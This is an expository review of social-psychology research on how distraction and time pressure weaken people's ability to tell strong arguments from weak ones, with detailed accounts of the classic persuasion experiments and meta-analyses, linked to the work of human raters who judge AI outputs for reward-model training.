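# Distraction and time pressure as limits on the ability to scrutinize arguments

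## What scrutinizing an argument takes, and how experiments measure it

People who are distracted or short of time when they take in an argument often tell good reasons from bad ones less well than people who can give it their full attention. Social psychologists have studied this for half a century, mostly through persuasion experiments in which students read or hear a message and then report how far they agree with it. Scrutinizing an argument means working out whether the reasons for a claim support it, which takes more than reading or remembering them. People who are paid to judge the output of AI systems need the same ability, and they have limited time for each judgment.

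A student at the University of Missouri might have two minutes before a lecture to read a policy statement urging the university to make every senior pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. The statement is fluently written, and its cover names the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor. One of its reasons is that a friend of the author's had to take such an exam and now holds a prestigious academic post. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) reports an experiment on undergraduates that used both this argument and this attribution. A reader with more time will probably notice that one friend's success is almost no evidence for the exam, but the student with two minutes may get no further than the name on the cover.

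### From claim to verdict

To evaluate the statement properly, the student has to take in the claim, judge whether each reason bears on it, recall any evidence against it (such as professors who never sat such an exam), and combine the results into a verdict. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) call much the same sequence "elaboration". In their account, people attend to the appeal, look for relevant information in memory and elsewhere, use it to examine the arguments, draw conclusions about the arguments' merits, and form an overall attitude.

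A person can complete some of these steps without the others. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied, and relates every option to what he knows of the subject. The other reads and understands the same questions, but picks "b" because his last two answers were "c". Both might be able to repeat the questions afterwards, so a memory test would not show which of them had thought about the subject. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message Cues in Persuasion* (Chaiken, 1980) makes a related distinction between accepting a message's arguments and accepting its conclusion. Someone who believes that experts are usually right can accept an expert's conclusion without accepting the arguments for it.

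How far a person gets through the steps depends on capacity (being able to think about the message) and motivation (wanting to). Students have a motive to think about a message on an exam if the exam will start next year, but not if it is ten years away. Static on a recording, or flashing lights that people have to monitor, reduces capacity without changing motivation. Researchers who use distraction or time limits intend to change only capacity, but they may not always succeed, since a short deadline can also suggest to people that nobody expects much thought from them.

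### What two theories of persuasion predict

Two theories, developed independently around 1980, organize most of this research. Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model places persuasion on a continuum. At one end, the central route, people change their minds because they have thought about the arguments. At the other, the peripheral route, they respond to a cue, such as the source's expertise or a confident tone, that can sway judgment without any examination of the reasons. As people's motivation or capacity to think about the arguments falls, cues have relatively more influence.

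Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model similarly distinguishes careful, "systematic" processing from "heuristic" processing, which applies rules of thumb like "experts know best". In *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken and Ledgerwood explain that people prefer heuristic processing because it takes less effort, and move on to systematic processing only if heuristics leave them less confident than they want to be. Even then, they need enough time and attention. Chaiken and Ledgerwood list time pressure and scant knowledge of the topic among the conditions under which cues alone tend to guide judgment.

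Both theories therefore predict that when capacity falls, the quality of the arguments will make less difference to how far people agree, and cues will make more. O'Keefe (1995), in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, stresses that this prediction concerns the relative weight of arguments and cues. Neither theory implies that arguments have no effect on a distracted audience, or that a careful audience ignores who is speaking.

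The heuristic-systematic model and the elaboration likelihood model differ over whether both kinds of processing can act at once. The heuristic-systematic model allows it, and Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe a 1994 experiment in which it seems to have happened. Participants read about a new telephone answering machine in text supposedly taken from either *Consumer Reports* or a Kmart pamphlet. Among those with a strong reason to get the answer right, the source added to the arguments' effect when it agreed with them. It had no influence when clearly strong or clearly weak arguments contradicted it. When the arguments were a mixture of good and bad, the source affected how participants judged them. Chaiken and Ledgerwood say that the elaboration likelihood model treats its two routes as mutually exclusive. That seems too strong, because O'Keefe reads the model as a trade-off along a continuum,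 and Petty and Cacioppo themselves write of relative importance. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) went further and dropped the division into two modes. Either way, a reader who has examined the reasons carefully may still lean towards a prestigious source, so the source's influence alone is poor evidence that scrutiny was missing.

### The argument-quality gap

Experimenters need a sign of scrutiny that does not depend on people's own reports of how hard they thought. The usual one comes from giving some people a message with strong arguments and others a message with weak arguments for the same conclusion:

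argument-quality gap = average agreement with the strong message − average agreement with the weak message

The gap in persuasion between the two messages should be wide if people have examined the reasons and small if they have not. To find out whether distraction reduces scrutiny, an experimenter needs four groups, so that each message is tested with and without distraction. The averages below are invented, on a scale from 1 (no agreement) to 11 (complete agreement).

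| | Strong message | Weak message | Gap | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Distracted | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 6 |

Distraction leaves average agreement at 6 but reduces the gap between the strong and weak messages from 4 points to 1. An experimenter who had used only the weak message would have reported that distraction makes people easier to persuade, by 1.5 points, while one who had used only the strong message would have reported the opposite. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of one variable (argument quality) depends on the level of another (distraction). The size of the interaction here is 4 − 1 = 3 points.

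Average agreement can also change with no loss of scrutiny. Suppose distraction put people in an agreeable mood and added two points to both full-attention scores, making them 10 and 6. Agreement would be higher, but the gap would still be 4. A narrow gap can show that evaluation has suffered, but not at which step, because someone who never heard the words properly will also fail to tell the messages apart.

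Petty and colleagues found interactions of this kind with 145 Missouri students, who heard the case for the exam over headphones. Some believed the exam might be introduced the following year, others in ten years. Argument quality affected attitudes more in the first group. The stated source, either the Carnegie Commission or a class at a local high school, affected them more in the second, though that result only just reached statistical significance. Both this study and Chaiken's 1980 experiments varied the participants' stake in the matter, so they provide evidence about motivation. The prediction about capacity needs separate tests, the best known of which are the distraction experiments that Petty, Wells and Brock published in 1976.

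In the Missouri data, the arguments also affected how qualified the author seemed, and did so more than the label, so arguments and cues may not be cleanly separate. On an 11-point scale, students who heard the Carnegie label rated the author's qualifications at 6.8, against 5.7 for the high-school label. Students who heard strong arguments rated them at 7.6, against 4.9 for weak ones.

### How researchers make strong and weak messages

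Researchers choose the arguments for the two messages by pretest. They collect arguments for one position, ask people to think about them carefully, and look at the thoughts that result. Arguments that draw mostly favourable thoughts go into the strong message, and those that draw mostly unfavourable ones go into the weak message. "Strong" and "weak" in this literature therefore describe how attentive readers react to the arguments, not whether the arguments are valid.

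Researchers find out what people thought by using thought listing. In Chaiken's first experiment, participants had three minutes to write down their thoughts about what the speaker had said. Two coders then sorted each thought as positive, negative or neutral, and as concerning the message or the speaker. "Reason for trimester not sound logically" was coded as a negative thought about the message, usually called a counterargument. "He was a little close-minded" was coded as a negative thought about the speaker. The coders agreed well, with correlations between .75 and .88. But the technique is laborious and the coding partly subjective, as Hornikx, Weerman and Hoeken (2022) point out in *An exploratory test of an intuitive evaluation method of perceived argument strength*, and listing thoughts makes people reflect more deliberately than they otherwise might.

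Petty and colleagues tried to keep their strong and weak messages from differing in other ways. Chaiken had compared messages containing six arguments with messages containing two, and they objected that the number of arguments can itself work as a cue, because a listener may side with whoever has more to say without weighing any of it. Their own two messages were the same length and had eight arguments each, and pretest readers found them equally easy to follow. The strong message relied on statistics and data, and the weak one on quotations, opinions and examples. One of the strong arguments in Petty and Cacioppo's materials cites a five-year study at Duke University, where grades supposedly rose by 31% after an exam was introduced, against 8% at comparable schools without one.

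O'Keefe objects that this procedure defines argument quality by its effects. If strong arguments are those that attentive people respond to favourably, then it is close to true by definition that attentive people prefer them, and a researcher who found otherwise would conclude that the materials were faulty. The objection is fair, but it applies only to the results from people who think carefully, since pretesting all but guarantees a wide gap between their responses to strong and weak arguments. The result of interest here is how that gap changes when the same messages reach people who are distracted or rushed, which pretesting does not determine.

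### Desirable consequences and good support

A more damaging criticism is that the strong and weak messages may differ only in how desirable their promised consequences are. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* (Areni and Lutz, 1988) distinguishes the desirability of the consequence an argument promises from how probable the argument makes it that the policy will bring that consequence about. The standard materials mix the two. Strong arguments for the exam promise better grades and higher starting salaries, while weak ones promise more parental support or, in one case, more anxiety among students. When Areni and Lutz had participants assess the arguments on both counts, the strong and weak sets differed only in desirability. A wide gap between the effects of strong and weak arguments might therefore mean only that people noticed which exam sounded nicer.

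*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) reports a different test, in which two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, checked eighteen of the exam arguments against a list of critical questions, such as whether some other explanation for the rise in grades was plausible. Unfavourable answers made up 25.3% of the total for the weak arguments and 3.1% for the strong ones. The weak arguments drew more unfavourable answers on both desirability (10.7% against none) and probability (14.6% against 3.0%). So the strong and weak arguments do differ in how well their reasons support the conclusion, though Areni and Lutz's participants had apparently failed to see it.

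The second half of the same study suggests how easily people miss such flaws. Sixty students at Nijmegen read a case for an oral final exam, which promised the same benefits in every version. The weak versions gave defective support for those benefits. One reported a rise in grades but mentioned that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials over the same period. Students who read the weak versions were as favourable as the others, even when the exam was to be introduced at their own university the next year. With fifteen readers per version, a modest difference in attitude could easily have gone undetected. But the small sample is less likely to explain why only 2 of the 302 thoughts the students listed mentioned any of the planted defects. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, also found that the desirability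 of the promised consequences affected how persuasive a text was, but the quality of support for their probability did not. Personal involvement made no difference to either result, which is a problem for both theories.

Part of this objection has a good answer. The exam messages argue for a policy by citing its consequences, so their strength depends partly on whether those consequences are desirable. A student who notices that extra anxiety is a poor reason for an exam has scrutinized that reason. If distraction stops people from noticing this, the narrower gap reflects a real loss of scrutiny.

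The reply does not justify extending the finding to subtler flaws. If attentive readers overlook a confounded comparison or a self-interested witness, they respond to arguments with those flaws much as they do to arguments without them, so there is little difference for distraction to reduce. An experiment using such arguments could show no effect of distraction simply because everyone did badly.

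### Agreeing with a claim and rating an argument

People may notice that one argument is better than another without agreeing with it more. Hornikx and colleagues gave 121 Dutch participants short arguments for 24 policies, varying both the desirability of the consequence and the evidence for it. For example, a subsidy for eco-friendly washing machines had the backing of either a committee of the European Parliament or the manufacturer Miele. Better evidence raised the average rating of an argument's strength, measured with a set of questions, from 3.95 to 4.27 on a seven-point scale, and a more desirable consequence raised it from 4.00 to 4.22. Average agreement with the policies stayed between 4.80 and 4.92 in all four versions. Only about five people judged each argument on each measure, and earlier studies that Hornikx and colleagues cite did find that both qualities affected agreement,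 though the probability of the consequence affected it less. Even so, asking people whether they agree can give different results from asking them whether the argument is good, and persuasion experiments mostly measure agreement.

A rater's job is to answer the second. Raters are people whom companies pay to judge AI outputs. A rater reads a request and one or more of a model's answers, then scores them or picks the better of two, usually under written guidelines and within a time budget, the time that the employer allows, expects or pays for on each judgment. Developers use large collections of these judgments to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people will prefer. A common version assigns each answer a number, *r*, and puts the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions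 fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The developer then trains the original model to give answers that earn high numbers. The reward model learns from the choices alone, whether a rater made them by checking the reasoning or by going along with a confident tone.

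## Distraction interrupts the thoughts a message provokes

The first psychologists to study distraction were interested in how people resist persuasion rather than how well they judge arguments. Leon Festinger and Nathan Maccoby suggested in 1964 that people who disagree with a speaker silently argue back as they listen, and that these counterarguments protect their opinions. If they are distracted during the speech, they will produce fewer counterarguments, and a speech they would normally reject may persuade them.

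### An amusing film and flashing lights

*Characteristics of Persuasive Settings* (Stiff and Mongeau, 2016) describes how Festinger and Maccoby tested this idea on college students with a professor's speech against fraternities. Some students watched a film of the professor speaking. Others heard the same speech while watching *Day of the Painter*, an entertaining but unrelated short film. Fraternity members, who had chosen to join the groups the speech attacked, accepted more of it if they had watched the unrelated film. The film made little difference to other students, who had less reason to argue back.

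Silent counterarguing would explain this, but so would mood, since a funny film may make people more inclined to agree with whatever they hear next. Other early experiments had the same problem, including one from 1965 in which the distraction was eating while reading the message.

Osterhouse and Brock (1970) distracted participants with flashing lights, which are less likely to put anyone in a good mood, and counted the counterarguments they produced. Participants who were distracted while hearing an unwelcome message produced fewer counterarguments and changed their attitudes more. Festinger and Maccoby would have predicted both results, but the results do not show whether the drop in counterarguments came before the change in attitude. People persuaded for some other reason would also have fewer objections to report when asked.

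Meanwhile, other researchers found the opposite effect on agreement. William McGuire had argued in the 1960s that people have to understand a message before it can persuade them, so distraction should make a message less persuasive by making it harder to take in. Two studies from 1968, one by Haaland and Venkatesan and the other by Vohs and Garrett, supported this prediction. Their distracted participants remembered less of the message and agreed with it less.

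### Justifying the effort of listening

In 1973 Baron, Baron and Miller reviewed this literature and proposed a different reason why distraction might increase agreement, based on Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. According to the theory, people are uncomfortable when their actions and beliefs conflict, and they often change the belief to remove the conflict. Following a speech while lights flash takes effort, and listeners who dislike the speech can justify that effort by deciding that the speaker had a point.

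This account, known as effort justification, explained much of the evidence about as well as interrupted counterarguing did. Unlike interrupted counterarguing, it implies that distraction may not damage listeners' ability to tell good arguments from bad ones. If they are only justifying their effort, distraction should raise their agreement with both.

In the same year, Regan and Cheng tried to resolve the conflict by using two kinds of message, one simple but unconvincing and the other convincing but complex. Distraction increased agreement with the unconvincing message and reduced agreement with the convincing one. We would expect this if distraction interrupts whatever thoughts a message provokes, since an unconvincing message provokes objections and a convincing one provokes favourable thoughts.

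But Regan and Cheng's messages differed in difficulty as well as quality, so each half of their result has another explanation. Distracted listeners may have agreed less with the convincing message because it was too complex for them to follow. They could follow the simple message despite the distraction, and may have agreed with it more to justify the effort. Ruling out these explanations would require strong and weak messages that were about equally easy to follow, and a check on whether distracted listeners had understood them.

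The three accounts make different predictions for such an experiment:

| What distraction mainly does | Agreement with weak message | Agreement with strong message | Argument-quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupts thoughts about the message | Rises | Falls | Narrows |
| Creates effort that listeners justify | Rises | Rises | Need not change |
| Stops listeners taking the message in | Falls or rises | Falls | Narrows |

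The entry in the last row is uncertain because it depends on how the weak arguments affect people who understand them. Listeners who miss the arguments will agree less if the arguments are mildly persuasive, but more if they are bad enough to put people off. Interrupted thinking and lost comprehension can therefore produce the same attitudes, and researchers can tell them apart only by separately measuring what people took in.

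### The tuition experiments

*Distraction can enhance or reduce yielding to propaganda* (Petty, Wells and Brock, 1976) reports two experiments of this kind. In the first, 132 students heard a three-minute message that gave either weak or strong arguments for raising tuition, which few students would welcome. While they listened, most of the students had to keep track of an X that flashed on a screen every 15 seconds (low distraction), every 5 seconds (medium) or every 3 seconds (high). The rest had no X to watch.

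The students then reported their attitudes, and the averages were as follows.

| | No distraction | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong message | 0.66 | 0.95 | −0.19 | −0.11 |
| Weak message | −0.84 | −0.46 | −0.17 | 0.23 |
| Gap | 1.50 | 1.41 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Average of the two | −0.09 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.06 |

The eight attitude scores average almost exactly zero, so a positive score probably means that a group was more favourable than the other students in the experiment, not that it wanted to pay higher fees.

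Without distraction, students who heard strong arguments were 1.50 points more favourable than those who heard weak ones. Showing an X every 15 seconds hardly changed this gap, but showing one every 5 seconds eliminated it. At the highest level of distraction, students who heard the weak message were 0.34 points more favourable than those who heard the strong one. This difference is probably due to chance, since the groups were small and no account of distraction predicts that people will come to prefer bad arguments.

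Agreement with the weak message rose by 0.29 to 0.40 points with each increase in distraction, for a total of 1.07 points. This rise closely resembles Festinger and Maccoby's result. Agreement with the strong message fell by 0.77 points overall, as McGuire would have expected, and all of that fall came between low and medium distraction.

Effort justification cannot easily explain these results. Students who heard the strong message tracked the same X as those who heard the weak one, so they had as much effort to justify, yet distraction made them agree less. A defender of the theory would have to explain why effort increases agreement with a weak case for higher tuition but reduces agreement with a strong one.

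A more serious rival explanation is that distraction kept students from understanding the message, so Petty, Wells and Brock also tested how many of the arguments students could recall. At medium distraction, recall was still intact but the gap had already closed. These students had apparently taken in the arguments but were no longer responding to their quality. At high distraction recall suffered too, so the missing gap there could mean that students hadn't taken in the message, hadn't thought about it, or both. The medium condition therefore matters most for the claim that distraction interferes with scrutiny itself.

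The thoughts students listed afterwards support the same conclusion. Those who heard the weak message listed fewer counterarguments when they had been distracted. The strong message gave listeners less to object to, so distraction had fewer counterarguments to prevent.

The second experiment replaced the unwelcome message with a welcome one, in favour of cutting tuition, and compared only low and medium distraction. As in the first experiment, distraction made the weak arguments more persuasive and the strong ones less persuasive. With few interruptions, students favoured the cut more after hearing strong arguments than after weak ones, but with more interruptions the strength of the arguments made no difference.

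Effort justification has trouble explaining this result too. Students who already want lower fees have little discomfort to resolve after hearing an argument for them, so on that theory distraction should do nothing, or perhaps slightly raise agreement with both messages. The result also suggests that listeners who like a proposal can still think of objections to a bad argument for it, and that distraction can stop them from doing so. This corrects Festinger and Maccoby's view of counterarguing as a way to defend an opinion.

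In the second experiment, the more distracted students, who were at the medium level of distraction, stopped responding to the quality of the arguments. Petty, Wells and Brock did not vary any cue, such as the speaker's expertise, so they did not test whether the students began responding to cues instead. Accounts of the experiment sometimes claim that this happened. Macmillan's textbook caption *The Effects of Distraction on Persuasion*, for example, describes "highly distracted" people who switched to the peripheral route, meaning that they relied on cues.

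### How much weight two small experiments can bear

The groups in these experiments were small. The first experiment divided 132 students among eight conditions, about 16 in each, and several of the statistical tests were only marginally significant. Averages from so few people vary a lot. The strong message, for instance, did better under low distraction than under none, for no obvious reason except chance. The figures therefore cannot show that scrutiny fails at a particular rate of interruption between one every 15 seconds and one every 5 seconds.

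Small groups also weaken the evidence from recall, because a test on so few people could easily have missed a slight drop in recall at the medium level of distraction. Even perfect recall would not have proved full understanding.

The measure of counterarguments has a different weakness. Students listed their thoughts after the message ended, so the lists may reflect what they remembered thinking, or what they thought up to explain the attitude they now held. The same doubt about cause and effect applies to Osterhouse and Brock, but it is less serious here because the experiment also used a strong message. If distraction changed attitudes first and the thoughts followed, that would not by itself explain why attitudes moved in opposite directions for strong and weak arguments.

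The theory predicts that more distraction leads to fewer favourable thoughts and fewer counterarguments. Stiff and Mongeau say that confidence in the theory should be lower because Petty, Wells and Brock found no positive relationship between distraction and the production of these thoughts. Their objection seems mistaken, at least as they word it, because the theory predicts a negative relationship. They could fairly object that the evidence from listed thoughts is less firm than the evidence from attitudes.

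Another experiment from 1976, reported in Tetlock's *The effects of inoculation, distraction and sensory deprivation on attitude change*, used a message that attacked a cultural truism, a belief so widely shared that people have hardly ever heard anyone dispute it. Neither a low-effort nor a high-effort distraction affected how well participants understood the message, how far they accepted it, or what they thought about it. Tetlock considered this a problem for effort justification, which predicts more agreement whatever the topic. The result seemed more compatible with interrupted counterarguing, because people who have never needed to defend a belief may have few counterarguments to interrupt.

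That explanation does not cover the whole experiment. Tetlock had given some participants a text beforehand that answered objections to the truism, and they did produce more counterarguments to the attack. If distraction interrupts counterarguing, it should have had an effect in this group, but it had none there either. Most likely, the distraction was too weak, since it did not even reduce comprehension, or the sample was too small, since the thesis's two experiments had only 100 participants in total. Tetlock recommended repeating the procedure with a topic that was not a truism.

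### What happens when researchers pool the studies

The strongest evidence against the theory comes from a 1986 meta-analysis, in which Buller statistically combined the results of 38 studies of distraction. Buller found little support for the idea that distraction works by disrupting counterarguments. Distractors unrelated to the communication, such as lights or noise, generally reduced attitude change by reducing comprehension. Buller described their overall effect as "moderate at best".

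Stiff and Mongeau report that, across different kinds of distractor, distraction was more closely associated with a loss of comprehension than with a loss of counterarguments. They conclude that outside distractions affect persuasion mainly by reducing comprehension. They note that several researchers think a distraction must be fairly large to reduce comprehension enough to matter.

Buller separated these studies from others in which the speaker caused the distraction, for example by standing too close or using unusually intense language. Such behaviour draws attention to the speaker. It was associated with slightly more persuasion when the speaker was highly credible (an average correlation of .15) and slightly less when the speaker was not (−.10). Its correlations with counterarguing (.00) and recall (−.02) were essentially zero. Stiff and Mongeau give the example of a computer engineer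 whose constant blinking in court distracted the jurors from testimony about the technology the engineer had developed. A speaker's odd manner is therefore a poor substitute for a second task in an experiment on capacity, because it changes what people notice and gives them something new to judge.

Buller's findings about outside distractors are hard to reconcile with a simple version of Festinger and Maccoby's theory. If distraction mainly suppressed objections, distracted people should usually agree more, but in the studies Buller reviewed they usually agreed less. Buller nevertheless doubted that the theory had been tested fairly, because of problems with how researchers measured counterarguments. According to Stiff and Mongeau, most distraction studies measured only counterarguments, if they measured thoughts at all, so they could not have detected a loss of favourable thoughts.

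Averaging across studies can also hide the effect of distraction, as the tuition experiment illustrates. Average agreement across its strong and weak messages was −0.09 without distraction, −0.18 at the medium level and 0.06 at the high level. A reviewer who looked only at these averages would have concluded that distraction did almost nothing, even though it had eliminated a 1.50-point gap between the two messages. In an average of studies that each used a single message, increases in agreement with weak messages would likewise cancel decreases in agreement with strong ones, and the result would depend mostly on how many messages of each kind researchers had written. Researchers studying persuasion usually try to write persuasive messages, which could by itself explain why distraction tended to reduce agreement.

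Pooling studies of strong and weak messages will also make the average loss of counterarguments look small, because a strong message provokes few counterarguments for distraction to remove. Buller divides the results by type of distractor and by credibility of the source, but neither division would correct for this.

The meta-analysis does not refute the finding that distraction narrows the argument-quality gap, because average agreement across strong and weak messages doesn't measure the gap between them. But pooling the messages does not explain Buller's evidence that distracted people understood less. In many experiments, people who seem unable to judge an argument under distraction may not have taken it in. A narrower gap is therefore good evidence of impaired scrutiny only if the experimenter has shown that distracted people still understood the message.

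Buller returned to the subject with John Hall in "The effects of distraction during persuasion", a chapter in Allen and Preiss's *Persuasion* (1998), a collection of meta-analyses. But the 1986 analysis has remained the standard reference, and Stiff and Mongeau still relied on it thirty years after it appeared.

### Multitasking and interruptions

More recent work on distraction mostly concerns people who use several media at once. Jeong and Hwang (2012), in *Does Multitasking Increase or Decrease Persuasion?*, compared people who gave a message their full attention with people who were also doing something else and treated the message as either their main or secondary task. Multitasking reduced both comprehension and counterarguing. Each of the two older theories had identified one of these losses. Poorer comprehension can reduce agreement because people miss the message's good points, but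 less counterarguing can increase it because they miss the flaws.

*Media Multitasking Effects on Cognitive vs. Attitudinal Outcomes* (2016), a later review of 49 experiments also by Jeong and Hwang, found that multitasking harmed cognitive outcomes but made messages more persuasive on average. Buller's review also found that distraction harmed people's grasp of a message, but it found that outside distractors made messages less persuasive. These opposite effects on persuasion are roughly what one would expect if the direction depends on the messages, although the studies also differ in their media and tasks.

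In the multitasking review, the harm to cognitive outcomes was greater when people had less control over the medium. The students in the tuition experiments had very little control because they were listening to a speech that continued even if they missed something, whereas a reader can stop and go back. In experiments published in 2001, distraction no longer changed how much the strength of the arguments mattered when people had more time to think about a written message.

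An interruption can also be deliberate. Stiff and Mongeau recall that one of them went shopping for a waterbed in the 1970s and had questions about the reliability of the mattress and heating element. Just as the salesperson invited questions, one of the salesperson's colleagues came over and told a tasteless joke. Friends who had worked in sales said such interruptions were planned, and most believed they helped sell beds. In five experiments, Kupor and Tormala (2015) similarly found that people had more favourable thoughts about a message and were more willing to act on it when a stranger broke into the presentation to ask for directions or a video paused as if it were loading.

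Kupor and Tormala attribute this to curiosity, since people want to hear the rest of a message that has stopped partway. Stiff and Mongeau reply that the interruptions may have disrupted counterarguments instead. Comparing strong and weak messages could help decide between these explanations. Curiosity might well make people listen more closely, which would widen the difference in persuasiveness between strong and weak messages, while disrupted thinking should narrow it.

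Distraction may also increase agreement in a way that has little to do with interrupting objections. In the three experiments of *Non-thoughtful persuasion is a matter of time*, some participants were under cognitive load, meaning another demand was using up their attention or working memory. In a simulated jury trial, longer exposure to the message persuaded these participants more than shorter exposure did, but the length of exposure made no difference to participants without the load. In the other two experiments, this pattern appeared only when the source was an expert. If people under load become more favourable merely because a credible message lasts longer, a rise in agreement is weak evidence about what happened to their counterarguments.

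### Replications of related findings

Nobody seems to have repeated the tuition experiments with a large modern sample. The nearest evidence is Christopher Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects, which Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* summarizes. Carpenter tested the broader prediction that argument quality matters more to people who think harder. Strong arguments had a larger advantage over weak ones when people processed the message carefully. The advantage was less pronounced in studies that measured attitudes both before and after the message. Unlike Buller, Carpenter included argument quality in the analysis, so opposite effects on strong and weak messages could not cancel out. But the analysis covered careful processing in general, and many experiments in this field vary people's motivation to think rather than their capacity.

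Large replications of research on need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys demanding thought, have been less encouraging. In the original research, argument quality had more influence on people high in the trait. Many Labs 3, a project in which many laboratories repeated the same studies, tested this on 2,365 people, and FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion* records the outcome as mixed. Participants found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, though the difference explained only about 3% of the variation in their responses. There was no reliable sign that this difference depended on need for cognition.

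Luttrell, Petty and Xu suspected that the Many Labs procedure was at fault, and obtained the expected result in 2017 with a revised version. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* reports a replication of their study at nine sites with 1,219 people. The interaction between need for cognition and argument quality appeared again, but was much smaller than before. Its effect size, *f*², was 0.025, meaning it explained between 2% and 3% of the variation the rest of the analysis left unexplained.

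An experiment needs about 315 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of that size at the usual threshold of significance. The first tuition experiment had 132, which gives it a chance of a little under half. The effect of distraction could be considerably larger, because an X that flashes every few seconds may well affect people's thinking more than a difference in personality does. But small experiments that detect an effect tend to exaggerate it, so in a larger group of students the same distraction would probably reduce the gap by less than the full 1.50 points.

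## Which step of evaluation fails, and whether more time repairs it

The moderately distracted students in the tuition experiments could still recall the arguments, but the quality of those arguments no longer affected their opinion of the proposal. They may not have judged whether each claim was plausible, or they may have judged the claims but not used those judgments in forming an opinion. Albarracin and Wyer (2001), in *Elaborative and Nonelaborative Processing of a Behavior-Related Communication*, tried to find out which step failed by measuring the steps separately.

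### A newsletter and a loud conversation

In their first experiment, 83 psychology students read a newsletter of about 657 words in favour of comprehensive exams, supposedly written for a coming referendum. It contained either four strong arguments (such as higher salaries) or four weak ones (such as extra anxiety), adapted from Petty and Cacioppo's materials. The students had five minutes and could read it only once. Finishing required reading about 130 words a minute, which is slow for an adult, so most of them probably had time to finish.

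All the students heard a recording of quiet coffee-shop noise throughout. While reading, half of them also heard a loud conversation between a man and a woman getting to know each other. This half rated their distraction at 7.10 out of 10, compared with 3.38 for the rest.

Albarracin and Wyer also manipulated mood, to see whether distracted readers would rely on a mood that had nothing to do with the exams. Before reading, students wrote a letter about an experience that had made them either very happy or very angry. The happy group then drank a cup of Coke, and the angry group drank a cup of bitter tonic water.

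After the loud conversation stopped, students rated how likely each promised outcome was, from 0 to 10, and how much they would like it, from −5 to +5. They also reported their attitude to voting for the exams and how they planned to vote. The table shows how much higher these ratings were after strong arguments than after weak ones.

| Strong minus weak | Undistracted | Distracted |
|---|---|---|
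| Likelihood of the outcomes | 2.08 | 2.10 |
| Desirability of the outcomes | 4.33 | 3.22 |
| Attitude to voting for the exams | 2.61 | 0.62 |
| Intention to vote for them | 3.91 | 1.77 |

Distraction made no difference to how far argument strength affected beliefs about the outcomes, but it reduced the argument-quality gap in attitudes by about three quarters. Albarracin and Wyer concluded that distracted readers could still judge the separate claims but could not combine those judgments into an attitude. They describe the combining step with a formula that Fishbein and Ajzen proposed in 1975:

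attitude = *b*₁*e*₁ + *b*₂*e*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*e*ₙ

Here *b* is how likely a person thinks an outcome is, and *e* is how good or bad it would be. Suppose a student rates higher salaries 8 for likelihood and +4 for desirability, and extra anxiety 7 for likelihood and −3 for desirability. Multiplying each pair gives 32 and −21, which add up to 11, so the student should mildly favour the exams. According to Albarracin and Wyer, a distracted student could give all four ratings when asked and still hold an attitude that depended little on them.

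Two further results support this reading. Albarracin and Wyer converted their measures to standard units because the scales differed. Distraction still reduced the effect of argument strength on attitudes (from 1.26 to 0.32) significantly more than the effect on beliefs (from 1.15 to 1.05) or evaluations (from 1.75 to 1.20). They also tested whether multiplying likelihood by desirability helped predict students' attitudes beyond the two separate ratings. It explained a further 6% of the variation among undistracted students and almost none among distracted ones.

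### Did distracted readers really judge the claims?

The questionnaire may have prompted some of these judgments. A student who had never considered whether exams would raise salaries had to do so to answer the question, after the distraction had ended. The intact beliefs therefore show that distracted readers had taken in enough to judge the claims when asked, but not that they had judged them while reading. If they judged the claims only when asked, the failure came earlier than Albarracin and Wyer supposed.

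The strong and weak newsletters also promised different outcomes, some of which would seem likelier than others to people who had read neither. Albarracin and Wyer could correct for this because every student also rated outcomes that their own newsletter had not mentioned. Without distraction, strong arguments raised the perceived likelihood of their outcomes by 1.20 points and weak arguments by 0.60. With distraction, the increases were 1.40 and 0.30. So roughly half or more of the two-point gap in beliefs came from the choice of outcomes rather than from the newsletter's arguments for them. The part that came from the newsletter was no smaller among distracted students, so the main finding still holds after this correction.

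The desirability ratings are less reassuring, because distraction reduced the effect of argument strength on them by 1.11 points. The reduction was not statistically significant, but an experiment with only 8 to 13 people per group could easily miss a real loss. Distraction also reduced the effect of argument strength on students' ratings of seven drawbacks that the newsletter had left out, such as extra work. Albarracin and Wyer infer that people first assess the outcomes a message mentions and consider others afterwards, if at all. Distraction may therefore impair the search for counterevidence as well as the final weighing.

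In their second experiment, Albarracin and Wyer tested the order of the earlier steps by asking 125 students who had read no newsletter to rate the likelihood and desirability of the same outcomes on a computer. Students rated desirability 0.42 seconds faster if they had already rated likelihood, but rated likelihood only about 0.1 seconds faster if they had already rated desirability. Albarracin and Wyer infer that people normally estimate whether something will happen before deciding how much they would like it. That would make judgments of likelihood the least vulnerable to interruption, though a difference in speed on a questionnaire is indirect evidence about how people read.

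Mood affected distracted students much more than undistracted ones. Distracted students in a good mood rated the exams 1.79 points more favourably than those in a bad mood, while undistracted students in a good mood rated them 0.73 points less favourably. The attitude scale may have exaggerated this, because it included items such as whether voting for the exams "ruins my mood" or "improves my mood", which an angry person might answer differently without thinking any less of the exams. But mood had a similar effect on how distracted students intended to vote, so the scale's wording cannot explain all of it.

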